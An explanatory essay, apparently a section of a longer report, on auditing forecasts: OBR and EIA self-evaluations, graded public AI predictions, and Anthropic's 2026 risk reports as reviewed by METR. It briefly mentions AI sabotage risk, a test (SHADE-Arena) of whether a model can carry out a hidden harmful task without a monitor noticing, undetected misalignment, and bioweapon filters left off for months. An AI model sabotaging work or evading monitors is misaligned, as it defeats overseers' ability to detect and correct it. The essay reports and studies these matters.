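Official economic forecasters have no secret sources to protect, so their experience can't settle whether audits should stay internal for that reason. It does help show whether forecasters stay candid when anyone can read their errors, and how critics use those errors.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, makes the government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires it to forecast at least twice a year and, at least once a year, to assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. Its latest assessment, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), covers the financial year 2024–25, when the government borrowed £152 billion. All three of the forecasts it examined were far too low (figures in billions of pounds, rounded):

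| Forecast made in | Borrowing forecast | Spending above forecast | Tax and other receipts above forecast | Borrowing above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 116 | 216 | 180 | 36 |
| March 2023 | 85 | 101 | 35 | 66 |
| March 2024 | 87 | 64 | 0 | 65 |

The oldest forecast came closest, but only because unexpected inflation raised both spending and tax receipts, producing two huge errors that nearly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the borrowing figure would have misjudged which forecast was best. The later forecasts missed partly because the government decided in autumn 2024 to spend more than it had planned when the OBR made them. The OBR must by law base its forecasts on current policy, and it reported how much of the gap the change explained.

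The OBR also used the report to answer economists who had argued that it underestimated how much the extra spending would boost growth. It had forecast 2 percent growth for 2025, but the economy grew 1.4 percent. The shortfall was about as large as the entire boost the OBR had assumed, so it concluded that it probably had not underestimated the boost. It admitted that one year of data could not settle the question, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without the spending. Its critics can use the same figures to reply.

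The OBR checks its own work, and the law does not give it an independent auditor. Other features limit its ability to overstate its accuracy. Its forecasts are numerical, a separate statistical office reports the outcomes, and the OBR compares its record with those of other forecasters. The Treasury receives the final report only two working days before publication, which leaves little time to press for changes.

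One choice in the OBR's 2026 report does show the weakness of self-assessment. The OBR usually reviews a forecast made five years earlier, which this time would have been the one from March 2020. Because that forecast predated the first lockdown, the OBR used a scenario from July 2020 in the main text and put the March figures in a supplement. The reason is sensible, but an intelligence agency could make the same argument about any estimate that a coup or war had made obsolete, and an outsider should decide whether to accept it.

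The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compares its long-term energy projections with what happened. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (March 2026) found that the agency had consistently projected too much growth in energy use and too little output of wind and solar power, natural gas and oil. In some years gas production exceeded even the projection that assumed unusually abundant supplies. The EIA attributes the errors partly to its main projection's assumption that current laws will not change. Congress kept extending tax credits for wind and solar power that the projection had allowed to expire. Readers who know this can correct for it, so the review is useful even though the EIA says its projections are not predictions.

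The EIA's reviews have become less regular. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) described the review as annual, although the next one was due two years later. The last two appeared in September 2022 and March 2026, and the EIA has not set a date for the next. The latest edition also replaces the tables of average percentage error for each quantity with charts and a larger data file. The tables had flaws. For example, the EIA noted that its percentage error for gas imports rose sharply as imports approached zero, because the error was divided by a tiny number. Researchers can now calculate more, but other readers no longer get a simple figure.

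Independence alone did not keep the EIA's reviews on schedule. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) explains that by law no other official has to approve the agency's forecasts. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* cites a legal duty to publish the projections themselves. The OBR is also legally required to check its forecasts every year, which probably explains much of the difference in how regularly the two agencies review their forecasts, though two agencies are too few to prove it.

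Neither agency has started writing more vaguely because of its published errors. But the law specifies what both must forecast, so they can't avoid difficult subjects. Intelligence analysts have more choice and might respond to public scores by writing less about those subjects.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

An agency could publish annual totals without releasing any estimates. Readers would need the number of estimates checked, the share too unclear to score, the Brier score (a measure of forecast error) alongside that of a simple forecasting rule, and how often events occurred when estimates used each probability word, such as "likely". The auditors would have to combine small groups of forecasts, for example by reporting one total for 300 forecasts about 30 countries, because "three out of three forecasts about Country X's missile tests were correct" is a useful clue for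 Country X.

The agency could release the estimates themselves later, on a fixed schedule, so that outsiders can check how the auditors judged them. The CIA's 2025 review carried a declassification date of December 31, 2050, but Ratcliffe, the director, released it six days after its completion. The CIA held back some of the validity studies for about half a century. In both cases officials chose the release date, and in 2025 the timing suited the director. A rule might require the agency to publish totals after one year and the text of resolved estimates after ten, with exceptions for sources still in use. Ten years is arbitrary, but it would have allowed Miller to study the nuclear estimates in the 1970s, while many of the analysts could still explain what they had meant.

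An outside auditor with a security clearance could check the work before then. The law would have to guarantee the auditor access to the files, or the agency could refuse as it did in 1996. Both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees could jointly choose the auditor for a term longer than a presidency. The agency could remove sensitive passages from the auditor's report but could not change the totals.

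The authors should still take part, because they know what they meant. Someone from the agency and the outside auditor could judge the same sample of forecasts separately and publish both results. If the agency found that 170 of 200 predicted events had occurred and the auditor found 160, readers would know how much the result depended on who was judging.

Rules fixed in advance about which judgments to check would protect any auditor from suspicion, including an internal one. The OBR's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that the office always evaluates its two most recent March forecasts, which gives it a consistent series from year to year. An intelligence agency could commit to checking every key judgment in its NIEs and a random sample of everything else. The auditor would publish any exception and the reason for it.

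The same approach would work for complaints of political bias. A board could randomly sample reports from several administrations, remove the dates, and have two graders score them against written criteria without knowing which administration each came from. This would not stop a director from retracting a report, but it would show whether the retracted reports were worse than the others.

The rules should also limit what managers may do with the results. A well-calibrated analyst who says "70 percent" will be wrong three times in ten, so an agency that retracts reports or disciplines analysts for single misses will punish good forecasting and encourage hedging.

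## How have public predictions about AI turned out so far?

Some people who have checked public predictions about AI find that forecasters expected too much, and others find that they were far too cautious. They disagree partly because they chose and graded predictions differently, and partly because the predictions were about different things. Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on tests. Those who made forecasts for 2025 did much better on test scores but made large errors in both directions about AI's effects on the outside world. Unlike the OBR, these forecasters have no legal duty to check their record, and most of them grade their own work.

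### Counting hits

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months. A year later it marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss and gives a one-line reason. It has graded 69 predictions so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partial hit counts as half.

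The State of AI Report publishes the reasons for its grades, so readers can check them, and some are generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scorecard in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, although the model reached 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters. The scorecard also lists a hit for the prediction that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of a major chart, citing a song that had "already" done this and one that reached number 27 in Germany. It gives a third hit for "progress in this direction" and a fourth for a prediction that the report broadened a year later. Without these four, the hit rate would be 42 percent.

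The authors attach no probabilities to their predictions, so a 48 percent hit rate could be good or poor. They argue that they mostly predict unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If such events normally happen one time in five, being right about half the time takes real insight. But readers may take a flat statement as a confident one. If every prediction meant "80 percent likely" and partly correct predictions counted as wrong, the Brier score would be 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. At least four of the correct predictions were that something would not happen or would stay much the same, for instance that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.

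A hit rate also treats a prediction that comes true late like one that never comes true. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The authors defend their strict deadlines, but giving a probability for each of several dates would be just as strict and still give some credit for the right direction.

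One of their nine predictions for 2027 is, in full, "AGI 2027." People define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in very different ways. Unless the forecasters settle on a definition before the year ends, they will be able to grade the prediction almost as they like.

### Which predictions people collect

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, grades 12 predictions about 2025 that people had made since 2023. The only fully correct one was Gary Marcus's forecast that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks in 2025. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year.

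Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The list is therefore good evidence that the most striking predictions about 2025 failed, but weak evidence of what informed people expected.

Only one of the 12 predictions included a probability. An AI researcher gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. No model did, so the researcher's Brier score is 0.36. Someone who was certain of success would have scored 1.

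### Grading a scenario

A scenario is harder to grade than a list of predictions because it describes a single chain of events without giving probabilities. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month account of how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For the predictions it could measure, it estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it judged most of the others to be on schedule.

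The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, AI models solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, up from 72, which is about a fifth of the expected gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

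The overall figure depends on how the group averaged these results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58 to 66 percent. A plain average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The group explained its choice, which made its own scenario look less accurate, so self-grading is not always lenient. An auditor would still want the method chosen before the results came in.

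Some of the outcomes were themselves estimates. The lowest category, how much AI speeds up AI research, moved at 17 percent of the predicted pace. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the figure was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. Kent had the same problem in the 1950s, when reviewers could check an old estimate only against a newer one.

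In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events moved at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and the averaging method. AI progress may well have sped up, but the group had also dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the one for SWE-bench. Because the two grades cover different predictions, a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from faster progress. The group's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the poll it used. It also found that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026.

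The group calculates that if progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, by mid-2027 a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This assumes that later steps will be delayed at the same rate as earlier ones, although the later steps depend on much more than test scores and revenue.

Outside readers disagreed about how accurate AI 2027's predictions for mid-2025 were. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) compared the scenario's only two numerical predictions for that period with the best published scores, and both scores fell short. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, the best score was about 45 percent, against a predicted 65. The same post criticized an early tracker that claimed "100% accuracy" for the scenario, because the predictions it counted were obvious, very general or already true.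 That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario.

The later reader had more test results, but the scenario's wording also allowed both verdicts. One of its authors replied to the July post that "mid 2025" meant the end of August and admitted never having made this clear. Commenters also argued over which SWE-bench score to count, since Anthropic had reported 80.2 percent for a model that made several parallel attempts at each problem. Specifying an exact deadline and test setup in the scenario would have settled both questions.

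Another outside tracker, run by someone with no ties to the group, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. About a year after publication it had the following count:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

This table gives three different success rates. By the tracker's own summary, 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 predictions with no clear status raises the rate to 87 percent, and counting only those already confirmed lowers it to 26 percent. The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about security and government had tended to come true earlier than predictions about the abilities of AI models. However, a prediction about a test score is much easier to mark as late than one about relations between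 governments and AI companies.

None of these grades is a probability score, and nobody could calculate one. The forecasters who wrote the scenario never said its exact sequence was likely, and by July 2025 their median dates for the main milestones ranged from about 2028 to 2033. Events can therefore fall behind the scenario even if its writers were good forecasters, as their results in a survey that year suggest.

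### Forecasts with numbers attached

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, invited people to answer a fixed set of questions about where AI would stand a year later. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, compares the median answers of the 421 participants with the outcomes.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
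|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
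| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and two were almost exact. Participants who forecast after OpenAI announced its o3 model that December had an advantage, because o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2 percent to 24. The worst forecast was for revenue. Participants saw an outdated starting figure, and the true one was probably about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have been too low even from the correct figure, at most $19 billion.

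Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecast was on the right side of 50 percent for two of the three, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time, because the two correct forecasts were only a little above 50 percent and the third was far too low. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, and the outcomes were OpenAI's decisions about its own products. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

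The participants were not typical. They came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. This half did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over a single year did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and therefore stayed anonymous on the public leaderboard. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of Lifland's colleagues ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, was 41st. The report gives ranks only for staff members who agreed to show their names, so it may leave out weaker results.

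Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, came third. In January 2026 Cotra reviewed those forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. Cotra still placed third because nearly everyone else had also missed the growth in revenue, so the high rank did not show that the forecasts were accurate.

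In the same post Cotra made new forecasts for the end of 2026, including five tasks that AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by then and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. In August Cotra scored all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It had not yet produced a coherent four-minute film. Fable and Sol disagreed about whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, which Fable thought it had probably already done without anyone documenting it.

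Among the harder tasks, AI was still far from organizing a wedding or writing an excellent text adventure. It was less clear whether AI could write a mathematics paper fit for a top journal. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper. Cotra thought the forecast had been "beaten in spirit".

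That one verdict could affect the final score more than everything else. If AI completes all five easier tasks by the end of the year and none of the harder ones, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04. If the mathematics paper also counts, it will be 0.10. Either would be better than the 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect from such odds, though with only ten questions, luck has a large effect on the score. The ten answers cannot confirm Cotra's broader judgment that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than forecast.

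Another of Cotra's forecasts may be impossible to resolve. METR estimates the length of programming task that an AI model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) Cotra raised that forecast to more than 100. But METR had so few long tasks that its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The original forecast was almost certainly too low, but the test may not be able to show by how much.

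### Test scores and real-world effects

The largest check so far goes back to 2022, before ChatGPT. From June to October of that year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, which the institute analyzes in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

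| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters much more so. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid progress in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent evidence.

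Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected more change in climate technology, where they were further off than the superforecasters. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Neither group's members, working individually, beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and people's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

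The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI and epidemics. Most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. Within months, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about an ability that researchers could test immediately.

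Their forecasts of the danger are much harder to check. In the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached milestones such as this one. AI did reach it, so by the experts' own reasoning the estimate should have risen about fivefold.

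It is not clear that the milestone changed people's estimates. After August 2025 the institute surveyed 77 people, a different mix of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have held different views, or people may say how a milestone would change their estimates and then not change them when it comes.

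The same 77 people also predicted the result of an experiment, and this time they expected too much of AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. It randomly chose who could use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report how many novices the forecasters expected to complete all three tasks:

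| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models were about as good as virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems, but they did not measurably help beginners do the work. So few people in either group succeeded that the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the models dated from the summer of 2025, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger ones. Still, it shows how judging the same forecasters by test scores and by practical results can lead to opposite conclusions. The superforecasters were the most accurate here and the least accurate on the tests of 2022, perhaps because they expected less change than the experts both times.

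Forecasters' errors don't simply divide into underrated test scores and overrated practical effects, because revenue is a practical effect and forecasters underestimated it by half. The survey participants and the scenario overestimated public concern about AI, which depends on what else worries people.

Organizers can also misread forecasts before anyone grades them. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its report on a three-year panel of AI experts, because it had presented the answers to one question as probabilities when they were not. Outside readers spotted the error, and could do so only because the institute had published the question's wording and the results.

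After seeing the results of the laboratory experiment, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A year without an epidemic would be almost equally likely under either figure, so for now only experiments and milestones like these can test such forecasters' judgment.

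## Do AI companies, evaluators and governments check their official risk judgments?

AI companies sometimes correct their official risk judgments, and outside evaluators have begun to review some of them. But no company or government appears to have published an overall score for its past judgments, so nobody can say how often they are correct. Mistakes in these judgments matter more than mistakes in public forecasts because companies act on them. A company that rates a danger "very low" uses the rating to justify developing and releasing more models.

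The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has published company-wide risk reports since February 2026 and has let the evaluator METR review parts of them. This makes its mistakes easier to find than those of companies that publish less, so these cases do not show whether its rivals judge risks better or worse.

### What an auditor could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, the automation of research, help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and help with making new ones. Anthropic rated them in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its staff could not agree on a specific likelihood for the danger from automated research.

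Nobody can calculate a Brier score from such ratings, and a few quiet months would reveal little about a very low risk anyway. It is easier to check the claims that support the ratings. Here is one example of each main kind:

| Claim | Example | Has anyone gone back to it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model is below a danger threshold | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" research | Yes, outside evaluators in May |
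| A threshold is near | Early November 2026: Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI | Yes, Anthropic about a week later |
| Safeguards will hold | February 2026: the risk from known kinds of weapons is "very low but not negligible" | Yes, Anthropic in August |
| Bad behavior will be rare | August 2026: severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" | Only the reasoning, in October |

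The February report also lists events that would undermine its argument about sabotage. One is the deployment of a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing. Another is a score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. An auditor could determine whether most of these events had happened, with little change to their wording, and how quickly Anthropic noticed each one. That would be a real check, although Anthropic gave no probabilities or dates.

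Anthropic had used a similar approach before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its rating for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to later models within a stated scope. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a new argument about newer models, including Mythos 5. Unless someone goes back to the February list, the new argument will replace the old one, as a new National Intelligence Estimate replaced its predecessor.

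### A correct judgment with weak evidence

In February, Anthropic had two sets of internal research tests that could have shown that a model was unable to automate the company's own work. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of the first set. On the second, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The tests could therefore no longer show that the model was clearly below that level.

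Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 technical staff. None said it was more than 50 percent likely that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had earlier found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. Even if 18 percent of all its technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

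METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and create much of the same danger, long before it replaced every researcher.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Its review comes close to an accuracy check, and it judges the quality of the argument separately from the truth of the conclusion, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommended.

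Outsiders might not hear about automation inside an AI company, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The survey's three months were over by the time METR published its review, but the question was whether someone *could* turn the model into a researcher, so only a successful attempt could have given a definite answer.

METR published separate reviews of the original text and of a revised version that it expected Anthropic to release. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The separate reviews preserve a record of the original judgment, without which later readers might never have learned that Anthropic's first argument was inadequate.

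Readers still couldn't check all of the February argument because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it depended heavily on non-public tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had changed from whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic crosses a threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the rule.

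Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. In the public version, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

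METR responded in November with two documents. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

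The second is METR's own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one scale.

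| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | "not yet" 2 |
| Anthropic, private August report | just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR, from an indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, from the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, from the index for all developers' models | 1.4 |
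| METR, overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

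These figures don't prove that Anthropic's public statement was false, because the best estimate is still slightly below 2 and the interval extends well to either side. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's figure is too low for Anthropic's rule if AI was already helping during that period, and too high if Anthropic had an unusually fast stretch earlier. The meaning of "a factor of 2" also depends on what has doubled. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace may require speeding up researchers' own work about tenfold, because they also need computing power to test their ideas.

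The stronger complaint is that Anthropic's public report gave readers the conclusion without the uncertainty. GAO made a similar criticism of NIE 95-19, but readers of that classified estimate could find the caveats elsewhere in the document. Readers of Anthropic's report could not, and the figure was very close to the threshold. The company believed its figure was probably too high, which gave it some reason to write "not yet", but it could have published that belief along with the possibility that the true figure was above 2.

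### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said it could not discuss evidence such as important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

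The reason is plausible, because a competitor who learned which methods were working would save time and money, and faster competition might increase the risks the assessment was meant to measure. But Anthropic decided alone what to remove, and a company can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing evidence. Readers can't tell whether or how often Anthropic did this. They do know that most of the best evidence is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that.

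Outsiders could not easily have found the acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated these models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. It did not ask to test them itself, so it relied on the company's records and interviews.

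Bot Mutiny describes other limits on the work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

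METR also published its review late, 113 days after July 15, the last day the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once would have in more than seven months. The company had newer models by then, so METR's verdict on the July ones could not help anyone decide whether to build or use them. It could still help readers decide how much to trust the next report.

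### A threshold met on expectation

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

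The rule allows this because it counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one. This makes sense for a warning, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without accepting that the July models had already crossed it. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

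To check the new statement, an auditor would need to know how fast Anthropic expected progress to become and by when. Otherwise, if progress stayed at 1.9 times the old pace, the auditor couldn't tell whether the expectation was wrong or just early.

Securities law may have encouraged the quick update. In the United States, a company can be liable for materially false or misleading statements in the documents it uses to sell shares, so it has a strong reason to correct them before the sale. That duty is meant to protect investors, so it covers AI risk only when the risk matters to the value of the shares.

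### Safeguards that were switched off

Anthropic's clearest correction concerns biological weapons. In February it rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", citing protections such as automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. In August it disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without the bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

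Anthropic then revised its February risk rating for the worse. rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low". Few institutions revise old risk ratings, and the agencies' validity studies of the 1950s seldom did so as plainly.

Nobody had to wait for an attack to find this mistake, because it concerned a fact about the safeguards. The figure of 133 million exchanges, about 12 million a month, measures how many lacked the filters, not how many were dangerous. An annual audit of safeguards could count such gaps and record how long each one lasted before someone noticed. Those durations are a better guide to the next report's reliability than the number of gaps the company happened to find.

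Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming information, provided that it was not leaving out the worst. A company that searches for its own errors and publishes them will look worse than one that does not search, at least until outsiders can check both.

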